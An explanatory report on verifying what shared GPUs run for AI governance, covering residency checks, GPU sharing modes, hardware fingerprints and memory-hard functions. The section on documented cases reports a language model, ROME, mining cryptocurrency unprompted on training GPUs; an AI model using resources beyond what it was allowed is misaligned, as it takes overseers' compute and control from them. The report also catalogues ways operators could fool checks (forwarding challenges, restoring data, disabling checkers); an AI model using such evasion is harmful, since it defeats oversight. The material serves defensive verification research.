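# Detecting memory outsourcing, virtualization and interference on shared GPUs

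## GPU memory, shared GPUs and the two parties to a check

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that performs thousands of arithmetic operations at once. Engineers designed the first GPUs to draw images, but data centres now use large numbers of them to train AI models and run those models for users. A single GPU can do either job, or several jobs for different customers at the same time. Regulators, treaty inspectors and cloud customers may want to know which jobs a particular GPU is doing, but the GPU usually sits in a machine that belongs to the party under inspection.

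Suppose a company reports to an inspector that one of its GPUs runs an approved chatbot and nothing else. The inspector cannot log in to the machine. She can only send requests over a network and read the replies, while the company's administrators control everything between the network cable and the chip. The report may be true, but the company could also have moved some of the chatbot's data elsewhere to make room for a second model, or split the GPU and presented one part as the whole. In this field, the company is called the operator (some papers use prover or worker) and the inspector is called the verifier (or challenger, or auditor). The chatbot is the declared workload, a computation that the operator has reported to the verifier.

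### Where data can sit

Several of the verifier's possible checks depend on how long data takes to reach the GPU's arithmetic circuits, which depends on where the data is stored. The H100, a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA announced in 2022, is a useful example because Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) ran their memory tests on it in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. Newer GPUs have more memory. NVIDIA (2024) lists 141 GB for the H200, compared with 80 GB for the standard H100.

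The closest storage is on the chip itself. According to NVIDIA (2022), the version of the H100 used in eight-GPU servers has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the units that do the arithmetic. Each has 65,536 32-bit registers (256 KB) for the numbers in use at that instant, according to NVIDIA's *Hopper Tuning Guide*. Each also has 256 KB of cache, a small, fast store for recently used data, and all the multiprocessors share another 50 MB of cache. The total is about 120 MB, which is too small for a language model of ordinary size or a large block of test data.

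GPU memory, also called VRAM, consists of 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in stacks beside the processor. NVIDIA's specification sheet rates it at 3.35 terabytes per second. Data stored there is called resident. Data stored farther from the processor reaches the GPU over a lower-bandwidth connection. NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs, carries 900 GB per second, and PCI Express (PCIe), the general-purpose connection to the rest of the server, carries 128 GB per second, with both figures counting both directions. NVIDIA's DGX H100 server holds eight of these GPUs, 2 TB of host memory (the ordinary memory of the server's main processors), and eight 3.84 TB solid-state drives for data. Its network cards connect the GPUs to any other machine that the operator owns or rents, at up to 400 gigabits per second according to NVIDIA's *Core Components*.

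The table converts these figures to one-way rates and adds the time one GPU would need to read 80 GB, its full capacity, from each place.

| Place | Capacity | Peak one-way rate | Time to read 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers and caches | about 120 MB | faster than GPU memory | does not fit |
| GPU memory | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 0.024 s |
| Neighbouring GPUs, over NVLink | 560 GB in seven GPUs | 450 GB/s | 0.18 s |
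| Host memory, over PCIe | 2 TB | 64 GB/s | 1.25 s |
| Local disk | about 31 TB | roughly 10 GB/s | about 8 s |
| Remote machine, over one network card | no fixed limit | 50 GB/s | 1.6 s |

Real transfers are slower than these peaks. The disk figure is a rough estimate for a single fast drive, and an operator who spreads data across all eight drives can read it faster.

Bulk reads from host memory are about 52 times slower than from GPU memory, while those from a neighbouring GPU are about 7 times slower. One 400-gigabit network card delivers nearly as much bandwidth as the PCIe link, so bulk reading alone would hardly distinguish host memory from memory on a nearby server. Small scattered reads can better distinguish them if each read depends on the result of the one before it. Each read then has to wait for a full round trip, which takes longer across a network than to host memory.

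### What fills GPU memory during inference and training

Inference means running a trained model, as a chatbot does when it replies to a user. The GPU needs the model's weights, the numbers set during training, for every word of output. At the common precision of 16 bits, each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights needs 14 GB and one with 70 billion needs 140 GB, or at least two H100s. The other large use of memory is the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a conversation so that the server doesn't have to recompute them for every later token. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each token adds 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (a key and a value) × 2 bytes, or about 330 KB. A server with 100,000 tokens of conversation in progress therefore uses 33 GB for this cache, and the amount rises and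 falls with traffic.

Operators can also shrink the weights by storing them at lower precision. Monfared and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, in about 9 GB of GPU memory. That is less than 16-bit weights alone would need, so their copy presumably used a lower precision. The amount of memory in use is therefore a poor guide to which model is running.

Training a model takes much more memory than inference. A common setup combines 16-bit arithmetic with Adam, an algorithm for updating the weights. It stores 2 bytes for each weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages of past gradients. At 16 bytes per weight, 7 billion weights take 112 GB, eight times the figure for inference. The GPU must also hold the intermediate results of each layer until it has computed the gradients.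 An operator can spread all this over many GPUs, move part of it to host memory, which slows training, or train only a small set of added weights. A full GPU memory is therefore consistent with either training or inference.

### Ways of sharing a GPU

An operator can run several workloads on one GPU using standard NVIDIA features, without tampering with anything. Cloud companies use these features because a single workload often leaves much of a GPU idle.

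Time-slicing gives each process the processor for a short turn. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* explains how to set this up in Kubernetes, a widely used system that assigns packaged programs (containers) to machines. An administrator sets the number of replicas in a configuration file. If it is four, a machine with one GPU advertises four. All processes get equal turns, so a customer who requests two of the four does not get twice the computing time. By default the software appends the word SHARED to the GPU's product label, but the operator runs the machine and can edit the label.

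The Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several processes run at the same time instead of taking turns. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* gives a limit of 60 clients per GPU at the default setting, though NVIDIA's *Concepts*, a page in the guide to partitioned GPUs, gives 48. An administrator can cap the share of the multiprocessors that each client uses, but the cap doesn't reserve any multiprocessors for that client, and work from two clients may run on the same one.

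Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU's hardware into up to seven instances. Each has its own cache banks, memory controllers and address lines to the memory chips, so one customer's heavy memory traffic should not slow another's. On an H100 split into seven instances, each gets 10 GB. Users can schedule jobs on an instance as if it were a physical GPU, which makes a verifier's job harder.

A hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer, can give one of them a whole physical GPU, which is called passthrough. It can also create virtual GPUs (vGPUs) and give one to each machine. NVIDIA's *Overview* of its vGPU product describes a fixed portion of memory that stays reserved for each vGPU until the administrator destroys that vGPU. The vGPUs either take turns on the GPU's processor or run side by side on MIG instances. The device in a virtual machine may therefore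 correspond to a whole GPU, a fraction of one, or several GPUs. NVIDIA states elsewhere in the same documentation that the guest machine uses a vGPU in the same manner as a passthrough GPU.

The next table follows NVIDIA's descriptions but adds that separate MIG instances share a board, its power limit and its PCIe connection. NVIDIA's comparison of the modes lists nothing that the instances share.

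| Mode | What it separates | What it leaves shared |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing in Kubernetes | turns on the processor | memory and the effects of faults |
| MPS | address spaces, so no client can read another's memory | scheduling hardware, caches, memory capacity and bandwidth; a fatal fault reaches every client on the GPU |
| MIG | multiprocessors, memory, cache, memory bandwidth and faults | the board's power and PCIe connection |
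| Time-sliced vGPU | memory and faults, by virtual machine | multiprocessors and other engines, in turns |
| MIG-backed vGPU | the same as MIG, by virtual machine | the same as MIG |
| Passthrough | the whole GPU, for one virtual machine | the host server |

Modes with similar names can provide different isolation. Time-slicing in Kubernetes provides no memory or fault isolation, whereas a time-sliced vGPU has both in hardware. Modes can also be combined, as when a guest machine that holds a GPU in passthrough divides it with MIG and runs MPS on each MIG instance.

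### Isolation and traceability

Two properties of a shared GPU matter to the verifier. Isolation means that workloads on the same hardware cannot read, alter or measurably disturb one another. Traceability is the ability to tell which workload ran on which hardware, when, and for whom. Monfared and colleagues mention both as things that an evasive operator compromises, but a shared GPU can have either one without the other.

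Isolation and traceability can fail independently on a shared GPU. For example, a company might run the approved chatbot on one of a GPU's two MIG instances and quietly rent the other to a customer who appears in no record. Neither workload can read the other's data or take its memory bandwidth, so isolation is about as good as a shared GPU allows, but traceability has failed completely. On another GPU, the verifier's own technician might start two declared jobs under time-slicing and write down what ran, when and for whom. The record is complete, but either job can fill the memory that the other needs, and each slows the other down.

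In some of these modes, NVIDIA's own tools cannot attribute GPU use to individual workloads, even when nobody is being deceptive. Under MPS, system monitoring attributes every client's activity to a single server process, so the clients have no separate usage records even though they have separate address spaces. With time-slicing in Kubernetes, the program that exports GPU measurements cannot associate them with containers.

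Traceability is the property that matters to the inspector with the chatbot. Strong isolation might even make her job harder, because a neighbour that cannot disturb the declared workload leaves less trace in its timing.

### What the verifier can trust

How much a check can establish depends on which parts of the machine the verifier can trust. Monfared and colleagues describe four cases.

In the hardest case, both the host (the server around the GPU) and the GPU are untrusted. The operator may have altered the firmware (the low-level software inside the hardware) or virtualized the GPU. Attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware about its identity and configuration, fails because the verifier has no reason to believe the signer. She still has her own clock and random numbers, and she may be able to measure the delay caused by a crowded GPU or distant data.

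The verifier is better off if the host has a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the main processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot, by design, read or change. A program in the TEE can generate challenges and log the replies faithfully, but the verifier still cannot see inside the GPU. Confidential-computing mode extends the protection to the GPU through a vendor-supported secure channel. This keeps the workload's data secret and partly protects the readings, but it does not guarantee control over the firmware or a full account of the resources used. The remaining case is a trusted host with an untrusted GPU, for instance when a government locks down its own server but has doubts about the GPU inside it. The host can then issue the challenges itself and check for delays.

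These cases do not fall in a strict order, since confidential computing arguably gives the verifier more than a trusted host with a suspect GPU does. The protections are also weaker in practice than in theory. Monfared and colleagues point to repeated attacks on the TEEs of Intel and AMD, and to recent low-cost attacks on NVIDIA's confidential computing. They target the case in which nothing is trusted, and they describe their measurements as heuristic indicators rather than proofs. That caution seems right, because their reported experiments include no altered firmware. They chose whether to put the test data in GPU memory or host memory, and then timed the result. Such a test shows how the hardware behaves under different loads, but it gives much less information about how a determined operator would respond.

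Asking the operator for usage readings would be simpler, but the operator could falsify them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the counters already in an H100, which cover arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, NVLink and PCIe traffic, and power. A reading passes from the chip to the verifier through firmware, a driver, a monitoring program and a network connection, all running on a machine that the operator controls. An administrator could replace the monitoring program with one that prints last month's figures. Monfared and colleagues say, without testing this, that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters. Ansari similarly considers the counters the weakest of three designs for on-chip metering against an adversary, because NVIDIA's engineers built them for debugging and they are accessible through firmware interfaces.

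Even an accurate utilization reading may not show what a GPU is running. A GPU that reports 90 percent utilization could be running a busy chatbot, or a quiet chatbot and another workload.

Ansari would still use the existing counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud providers cooperate. This is reasonable as long as the provider has little to gain from a false figure. The company with the chatbot may have much to gain, so a favourable reading from its own machine adds little to what it has already said.

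## The deceptions a check must catch and the traces they leave

The inspector cannot rely on the company's own readings, so she has to decide which false reports worry her and what each would look like from outside. Monfared and colleagues mention memory outsourcing, virtualization and interference in passing as evasive behaviours. These are hard to test for as stated, because outsourcing is something an operator does with data, virtualization is an ordinary way of presenting hardware, and interference is a side effect of sharing that a dishonest operator would rather avoid.

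*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI), gives a more usable list of ways to get around timed challenges. In these challenges, a machine must quickly answer a question about data it should be holding. An operator can store the data elsewhere, recompute it on demand, have another machine do the computation, or disable the checker.

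That list leaves out an operator who answers honestly and later moves the job. Alpay and Alpay (2026) fill some of the gap in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They designed checks for people who rent GPUs from a dishonest provider, who may substitute a different GPU, move a job after the customer has recorded the GPU's identity, misstate the datacentre's location, or replay evidence from another machine.

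### Keeping the data elsewhere, or not keeping it

Suppose the inspector has put 60 GB of random data, the amount Monfared and colleagues used, into the 80 GB memory of the company's H100. This leaves too little room for a second large model. If the company moves the data to host memory, it gets back enough space for the 16-bit weights of a 30-billion-weight model. Moving the data weakens traceability because the GPU can then do unrecorded work. It weakens isolation only if the data ends up on hardware that other customers use.

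The trace is a delay in the answers, which took over 350 milliseconds longer when Monfared and colleagues kept the data in host memory. They did not report tests of other locations, but the bandwidths allow a rough estimate. If the delay scales with transfer time, it would be only about 45 milliseconds for a neighbouring GPU and over two seconds for a single local disk.

Host memory and a remote machine on a fast network are hard to distinguish with bulk reads. They may belong to the same response-time domain, Cankaya's term for a set of memory locations whose response times are too close to distinguish with the verifier's clock. For small reads, Cankaya puts local host memory at 70 to 200 nanoseconds and a fetch from another server at 1 to 2 microseconds, but knows of no demonstration that a timing probe on the network can measure the difference. This uncertainty is acceptable if the inspector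 only wants to know whether the data has left the GPU, but it matters more if the company has declared that the data is in the server's host memory.

An operator can also delete some kinds of data and rebuild them when someone asks. In the earlier Llama 3.3 70B example, the company could rebuild the 33 GB key-value cache from its 100,000 tokens of text, which take up less than a megabyte. At two operations per weight per token, rebuilding it would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, or roughly two seconds on eight H100s at their peak rate. The inspector would see a late answer and, if she can measure power, a burst of activity.

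Model weights and random data that the verifier generates herself have no comparable short recipe, which is why such checks use incompressible data. However, sending tens of gigabytes to every GPU takes time, and Cankaya mentions having the device generate the data itself by hashing. The operator would then have the recipe, so the verifier would have to ensure that rebuilding the data takes longer than her deadline allows.

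Restoring the data just before a check is harder to catch. The company could use the memory for other work and put the 60 GB back when it expects a question. At the peak PCIe rate the copy takes slightly under a second, so a second's warning would be enough. The answer itself would show nothing unusual.

The inspector therefore has to check at unpredictable times. Monfared and colleagues waited a random time between zero and two minutes before each challenge. If the data is missing 1 percent of the time, and every check made during those periods detects it, Cankaya's sampling formula gives a 95 percent chance of at least one detection in 300 checks, which take five hours at an average of one a minute. Cankaya would also fill the machine's memory completely, so that the operator has no spare room.

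### Letting another machine answer

Instead of fetching the data, the company can forward the question to a second GPU that holds the data and return that GPU's answer. This frees the entire declared GPU. It need not weaken isolation, but the inspector's records now describe the wrong chip.

Forwarding also adds much less delay than moving the data does. The reply in Monfared and colleagues' scheme is one digest, which is 32 bytes if the GPU uses SHA-256. Sending it across a datacentre takes microseconds, so a timing check set to detect delays of hundreds of milliseconds would miss it.

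Hardware differences may be more useful to the inspector. Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences, which identifies the GPU's model but not the individual GPU. They accept that an operator could pass the work to another GPU of the same model. That limitation is acceptable if the inspector wants to know how much H100 capacity the company has committed, as long as she tests all the declared GPUs at once. Otherwise the company could use one spare H100 to run the tests for several others in turn.

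It is a poor compromise if she cares about one particular H100. Alpay and Alpay measure how long each multiprocessor on a chip takes to reach memory, and argue that a substitute chip would not reproduce the original's pattern. In their experiment, the pattern distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000, which are different products. They rely on earlier research for the claim that it also differs between two GPUs of the same model.

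### Presenting less hardware than the customer pays for

A provider can make extra money by renting out part of a GPU at the price of a whole one, or a cheaper GPU model at the price of a more expensive one. In the inspector's case, the company gains hidden capacity. If it gives the approved chatbot half of a GPU and reports that the chatbot needs all of it, it can use the other half for something else. Every sharing mode reduces traceability, and time-slicing and MPS also weaken isolation.

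A MIG instance is fairly easy to expose if the verifier knows the memory capacity and speed to expect from a whole GPU. One seventh of an H100 cannot hold 60 GB of test data, and it computes and reads memory more slowly. A time-sliced virtual GPU is harder to spot because it has all the multiprocessors during its turn, so it may slow down only when a neighbour is busy. Monfared and colleagues also note that virtualization hides low-level measurements, so software readings taken inside a virtual machine may help little.

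A cheaper GPU model differs in memory layout as well as speed, and an operator can't change the layout by editing the product name in software. Alpay and Alpay found a clear two-way split in the memory system of an H200 but no division in that of a V100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2017.

### Moving the job, and running another beside it

A check describes the GPU only at the time it runs. Afterwards the provider can move the customer's job to a cheaper GPU and show the good one to the next customer. The move can be detected only if someone repeats the measurements and compares the results. The provider can also present the results of an old check as new, unless the verifier includes a fresh random number in each challenge.

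Moving a machine to another city also changes the network delay. Alpay and Alpay timed messages from 169 public measurement points to a rented B200, discarded one impossible reading, and placed the machine within 44 km of its stated site. Very short round trips are strong evidence that a machine is nearby, because a host cannot make a signal arrive sooner than physics permits. Long ones prove little, since a dishonest host can add delay to look farther away.

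An operator who runs an undeclared workload alongside the declared one gets extra output from hardware that the verifier believes she has accounted for. This always reduces traceability and usually reduces isolation too. A large second model may push the verifier's test data out of GPU memory, but a small one may fit beside it, because 60 GB of test data leaves 20 GB free on an H100.

A small model can still compete for the processor, so a contention probe (a test computation that slows down on a busy GPU) may reveal it. Cankaya suggests another approach, estimating the memory, bandwidth and arithmetic that the declared work should need and comparing the estimate with the tokens actually produced, but reports no results yet. The comparison would need a good model of ordinary inefficiency, since an idle period and a hidden job can leave the same gap in output.

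Some undeclared work leaves no distinctive trace in the hardware. Cankaya considers running an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. The weights, memory use and arithmetic can match the report exactly, so the inspector would have to examine the inputs and outputs.

### Disabling the checker

A checking program on the operator's machine is as vulnerable to tampering as a monitoring program. The operator can make it report success without doing the work, or stop it and blame a fault. The operator can then do whatever else it wants, and the verifier can no longer judge isolation or traceability.

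A missing response is the obvious trace, but faults are common enough that the operator can blame them the first few times. A forged success is worse because it looks like compliance. Cankaya insists that a device under the verifier's control measure the response time, which removes one opportunity for forgery. The verifier can also demand answers that only the real computation would produce. She can use a timed checksum of the program's code to protect the program itself, though attackers have defeated such checksums on simpler devices.

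### Why a trace does not reveal intent

Cankaya points out that a failed check doesn't reveal whether the cause was cheating, a random memory error or a bug in the verifier's software. The parties can't excuse every anomaly as a malfunction, because cheating would then carry little risk, or treat every bug as a violation, because the agreement would soon collapse. Cankaya proposes that both sides agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, which must end by attributing the problem to either error or malice.

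Honest operators produce many of the same traces because GPU memory is expensive. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, can keep some of a model's weights in host memory and copy them to the GPU when needed. Other serving software moves the key-value cache of an idle conversation to host memory and brings it back when the user replies. DeepSpeed, Microsoft's open-source training library, can keep Adam's running averages in host memory and update the weights on the CPU. Training programs also routinely discard intermediate results and recompute them later, doing extra arithmetic to save memory as a cheating operator would.

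A company can fail a residency check even when it runs the declared model. When Monfared and colleagues ran the model Qwen2.5-72B beside their 60 GB of test data, the two did not fit in the H100's memory, so part of the test data spilled into host memory and the answers arrived late. The researchers set up this conflict themselves, but a company that loaded a newly approved model without considering the inspector's data would get the same result.

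Pooling makes it normal for a GPU to switch between workloads. *PEARL* (2026) describes a system for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and a training program then adjusts its weights. The training GPUs would otherwise sit idle during some of the attempts, so PEARL uses them to generate more attempts. It also adds GPUs that the cloud provider may reclaim at short notice. On a set of software-engineering tasks, this gave 2.17 to 2.79 times the throughput of a system with fixed resources. A gain that large gives operators a good commercial reason to move work between GPUs, so a GPU declared for training may be running inference when the challenge arrives.

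Cloud providers also move work for their own reasons. In *Athanor* (2026), a four-day research campaign run by AI agents started with four groups of GPUs, and the platform took back three of the groups, at hours 46, 70 and 94. A verifier who fingerprinted the GPUs on the first day would have found most of them gone by the end. Jobs held the GPUs for 93 percent of the available hours, but readings from the GPUs showed computation for only about 75 percent. For 155 GPU hours, GPUs ran at under 10 percent utilization because a training step was waiting for its slowest attempt to finish. Low or irregular use is therefore weak evidence that an operator is hiding something.

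The verifier's best option is probably to have the operator declare offloading and pooling in advance. Keeping weights in host memory is then acceptable if reported, and the verifier can test whether the measurements fit the declared arrangement. This test can reveal a mismatch, but it can't distinguish an operator who hid a change from one who forgot to report it.

### Documented cases

Well-established cases from 2024 to 2026 are scarce, and in none of those below was a cloud company caught selling a slice of a GPU as a whole one. The closest involves io.net, a marketplace where people offer computing power in return for cryptocurrency rewards. In The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*, io.net's chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, describes a spike in April 2024, when about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect. The people behind them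 wanted rewards for hardware they did not have.

According to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*, the methods reportedly included virtualized GPUs that other people sold for the purpose. Attackers also used leaked user IDs to display nonexistent machines on io.net's public list, which had recently shown over half a million machines. Shadid said tests had verified 120,000, though Protos questioned that number too. The case shows that sellers will fake GPUs in bulk when nobody runs any work on the hardware before paying for it. It is weaker evidence about a single sophisticated operator, who would fake far fewer and take more care.

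Another case involves servers that inspectors came to see in person. In March 2026, the US Justice Department announced charges against three people for conspiring to send AI servers to China in violation of export controls (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). They include Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege that the defendants placed non-working replicas in warehouses so that compliance staff would believe the real servers were still in Southeast Asia (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports a further allegation that the defendants moved serial-number labels onto the replicas and used them again to fool a Commerce Department audit.

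Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The details about the replicas come from the indictment, and the plea alone does not establish all of them.

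If the allegations are accurate, even a simple computational challenge would have exposed the replicas, because they had no working GPU to answer it. The defendants would have had to forward the challenge to the real servers, and the distance would have added delay.

The third case is the only one in which GPU capacity was diverted from declared work, and an AI agent diverted it. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the servers used to train ROME, a language model trained to write and run software. ROME's developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. They then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs and found that the flagged traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was running code. Among other things, the model had mined cryptocurrency on GPU capacity assigned to training,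 without being prompted to.

A verifier that reported an undeclared workload on those servers would have been correct, but the operator wasn't cheating, since the developers didn't know about the workload. They discovered it through network traffic, not GPU measurements. Their account of the incident doesn't include how much capacity was diverted, so it is hard to say whether a contention probe would have detected it.

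### Matching each deception to a check

| Deception | What suffers | Trace | Check that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving data to host memory, disk, another GPU or a remote machine | Traceability | Late answers; the delay depends on the location | Timed residency check |
| Rebuilding data on demand | Traceability | Late answers and extra arithmetic | Timed residency check with incompressible data |
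| Restoring data just before a check | Traceability | None, if the operator has enough warning | Residency checks at random times; filling the whole memory |
| Having another machine answer | Traceability | A very short delay; different hardware behaviour | Hardware fingerprint; challenging all declared GPUs at once |
| Presenting a partition as a whole GPU | Traceability; also isolation in some sharing modes | Too little memory, bandwidth or processing power | Filling the memory; tests of the whole GPU's capacity |
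| Presenting a cheaper model as a dearer one | Traceability | Different memory layout, speed or rounding | Hardware fingerprint |
| Moving a job after the check | Traceability | A changed fingerprint or network delay | Repeated fingerprints, with a fresh random number each time |
| Running an undeclared workload alongside | Traceability; usually isolation, except under MIG | Slower test computations; displaced data if the workload is large | Contention probe; filling the memory |
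| Disabling the checker | The verifier can judge neither | Silence, or success without the work | A clock the verifier controls; attestation or a timed checksum of the checking program |

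## Running a memory residency check

The residency check that Monfared and colleagues published in February 2026 measures how long a GPU takes to respond to a query about data that should be in its own memory. To use it, an inspector would need the company to run her program, set aside most of one GPU's memory, and respond whenever she sent a query.

### One round of the check

Before the first round, the inspector loads 60 GB of random data, called the challenge data, into GPU memory. Each round has five steps.

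1. The inspector waits for a random time between zero and two minutes.
2. She generates a batch of nonces, random numbers that she uses only once, and sends them to the GPU. The server's network card can write them directly into GPU memory without involving the main processor.
3. The GPU makes a pass over the challenge data that masks it using a nonce, and then runs many copies of a hash function called Argon2id in parallel. (A hash function turns an input into a short output that nobody can predict without doing the computation.) Each copy mixes in challenge data as it runs.
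4. The GPU joins the outputs, hashes them again with a fast function such as SHA-256, and returns the resulting digest.
5. The inspector checks that the digest is correct and that it arrived in time.

The inspector needs to check both the digest and the response time. A correct digest that arrives late could come from a machine that had to fetch the data from elsewhere, and a fast reply with the wrong digest could be any 32 bytes. Because a single digest covers all the copies, one wrong bit anywhere makes it wrong, and the inspector can't tell where the error is.

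Monfared and colleagues do not explain how the verifier works out the correct digest. Argon2id has no shortcut for checking a digest, so she presumably has to keep the challenge data and do the same computation herself. She can do this in advance because she chooses the nonces. If she puts different data on each of a thousand GPUs, she would need to store 60 TB, or keep a secret seed from which she can regenerate each block. Putting the same data on every GPU would take less storage, but the company could then keep one copy and use it to answer for several GPUs.

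The researchers recorded the total time for each reply and the kernel time, which is the time the GPU spent on the computation. They write that the difference between the two reflects residency. This is hard to follow, because in their slow runs the GPU could read host memory directly during the computation, which should lengthen both times equally. The kernel time also comes from the operator's machine, so the inspector would do better to rely on the total time, measured with her own clock.

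### Memory-hard functions

Argon2id is a memory-hard function: a computer with enough memory can compute it quickly, but one without enough takes much longer. Cryptographers developed these functions to protect passwords, for reasons that *Static-Memory-Hard Functions and Nonlinear Space-Time Tradeoffs via Pebbling* (Dryja, Liu and Park, 2018) explains. A thief who steals a website's list of hashed passwords has to guess passwords and hash each guess, and custom chips can make each hash far cheaper for the thief than for the website. Memory chips are a commodity that costs roughly the same for everyone, so a hash that mainly uses memory removes much of the thief's advantage.

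Biryukov, Dinu and colleagues, in *Argon2 Memory-Hard Function for Password Hashing and Proof-of-Work Applications*, specify the computation. The function hashes its inputs, including the nonce and an optional secret key, into a 64-byte starting value. It then fills its working memory with blocks of 1,024 bytes. The starting value determines the first two blocks, and two earlier blocks determine each later one:

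Bⱼ = G(Bⱼ₋₁, Bᵢ)

Here G is a mixing function, Bⱼ₋₁ is the preceding block, and Bᵢ is an older block. The output is a hash of the last block. Argon2's variants differ in how they choose the older block. Argon2d uses the contents of the preceding block, so nobody can know which older block comes next without computing everything up to that point. Argon2i follows a pattern that is the same for every password and nonce. Argon2id follows Argon2i's method for the first half of its first pass over memory, then switches to Argon2d's.

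Someone might try to save memory by throwing away every other block. Whenever the function needs a missing block, they have to recompute it from two others, which may also be missing. This takes extra time, and how much depends on the function. The increase is fairly small for scrypt, an earlier memory-hard function. According to *Data-Dependent Memory-Hard Functions* (Blocki and Holman, 2025), a computer with room for only s blocks can compute scrypt in N²/s steps, where N is the number of steps in an ordinary run. Halving the memory therefore at most doubles the time, and a GPU with spare arithmetic capacity might easily handle the extra work.

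Blocki and Holman compare several measures of memory use. If σₜ is the memory in use at step t, cumulative memory complexity is the sum of σₜ over all steps, and sustained space complexity is the number of steps at which σₜ is at least some threshold. The second measure is closer to what the inspector needs, since a computation whose memory use peaks briefly leaves the memory free the rest of the time. No function can force a computer to hold memory proportional to N, because a strategy using about N/log N memory always exists, although it takes exponential time. Designers therefore aim to ensure that low-memory strategies have high cumulative memory complexity. For a new function called DEGSample, Blocki and Holman prove that any algorithm either holds memory proportional to N for a number of steps proportional to N, or has a cumulative memory complexity of roughly N²·⁵ instead of the ordinary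 N². They also prove the first non-trivial bounds of this kind for Argon2id.

The fixed access pattern is the weaker part of Argon2id. *Open Sesame* (2016) reports attacks that compute single-pass Argon2i in a fifth of the memory with no extra time. Monfared and colleagues run Argon2id in a single pass, half of which works like Argon2i, and do not say why they preferred it to Argon2d. The fixed pattern protects passwords from attackers who can observe memory access, but the residency check has no password to protect. Biryukov and colleagues describe Argon2d as suitable for proof-of-work applications that do not face that threat, so Argon2d looks like the better choice here.

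This weakness affects only the function's own working memory, which Monfared and colleagues set to 1 MiB per copy. Biryukov and colleagues recommend 2 GiB, or 64 MiB where memory is scarce. The 1 MiB setting is understandable, because a GPU needs thousands of parallel tasks to stay busy. With 60 GB of challenge data on an 80 GB H100, the remaining memory fits about 19,000 copies at 1 MiB but only nine at 2 GiB. However, the small setting means that Argon2id, which occupies memory only while it runs, does not keep the 60 GB in place.

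Dryja and colleagues also noticed that the usual definitions of memory-hard functions count memory used during a computation but ignore data stored beforehand. They propose static-memory-hard functions, in which one part builds a large table once and the other answers questions by looking things up in it. Anyone who stores noticeably less than the full table must fill the same amount of memory again, for many steps, to answer more questions than the stored data covers.

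Such a function would let the inspector send a short recipe instead of 60 GB of random data, but the known constructions look too slow. In the simpler one, the number of hash computations needed to build the table grows with the square of the table's size. Ignoring constant factors, a 60 GB table of 1 KB entries would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ computations, or six weeks at a billion per second. Sending random data is cruder, but the inspector can load it in seconds or minutes.

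### Random data, unpredictable reads and new nonces

The company will keep the challenge data in GPU memory only if it has no easier way to answer in time. If the data were compressible, it could store a 30 GB version and unpack pieces as the GPU needed them. Random data prevents this because there are 2ⁿ possible blocks of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ descriptions that are at least k bits shorter. Whatever compression method the company uses, the chance that it can shorten a random block by k bits or more is therefore below 2¹⁻ᵏ. For a saving of just 100 bits, that is less than one in 10²⁹. This limit no longer holds if the company learns a seed that generates the data, so an inspector who uses a seed has to keep it secret.

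An unpredictable reading order matters most if a challenge reads only part of the data. A company that knew which gigabytes the next challenge would use could keep those in GPU memory and move the rest. Even if a challenge reads everything, a known order would let the company start with the part it had kept while copying the rest back, which would hide some of the delay.

Researchers who check the software on a device face a similar problem. *SAGE* (2022) describes a timed checksum that shows whether a GPU is running an unmodified program. An attacker can alter the program, keep a correct copy of the altered part elsewhere, and redirect the checksum's reads to that copy. *SAGE* recommends pseudorandom reads because they make the redirection take longer.

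*SMARM+* (2026) covers small devices whose security code measures memory one block at a time while malware moves around to avoid it. If the malware knew the order, it could wait until the security code had measured a block and then hide there. Otherwise, its best strategy is to move after every measurement. If it fits in one of n blocks and moves at random, its chance of escaping a full pass is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37 percent when n is large. Its chance of escaping ten passes in a row is then about 1 in 22,000.

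Monfared and colleagues say that each memory access in their check depends on the result of the one before. They do not explain how Argon2id's choice of an old block determines which challenge data the GPU reads. If the same choice selects both the old block and the challenge data, half of the challenge reads follow the fixed pattern, and the company could work out their positions in advance. Using Argon2d would also remove this doubt.

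The nonce has to be new each time because the company could otherwise save the 32-byte digest and discard all 60 GB. *SAGE* similarly makes its checksum depend on an unpredictable challenge so that attackers can't replay old answers or compute new ones ahead of time. A 16-byte nonce, the length Biryukov and colleagues recommend for passwords, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many for the company to compute every digest in advance.

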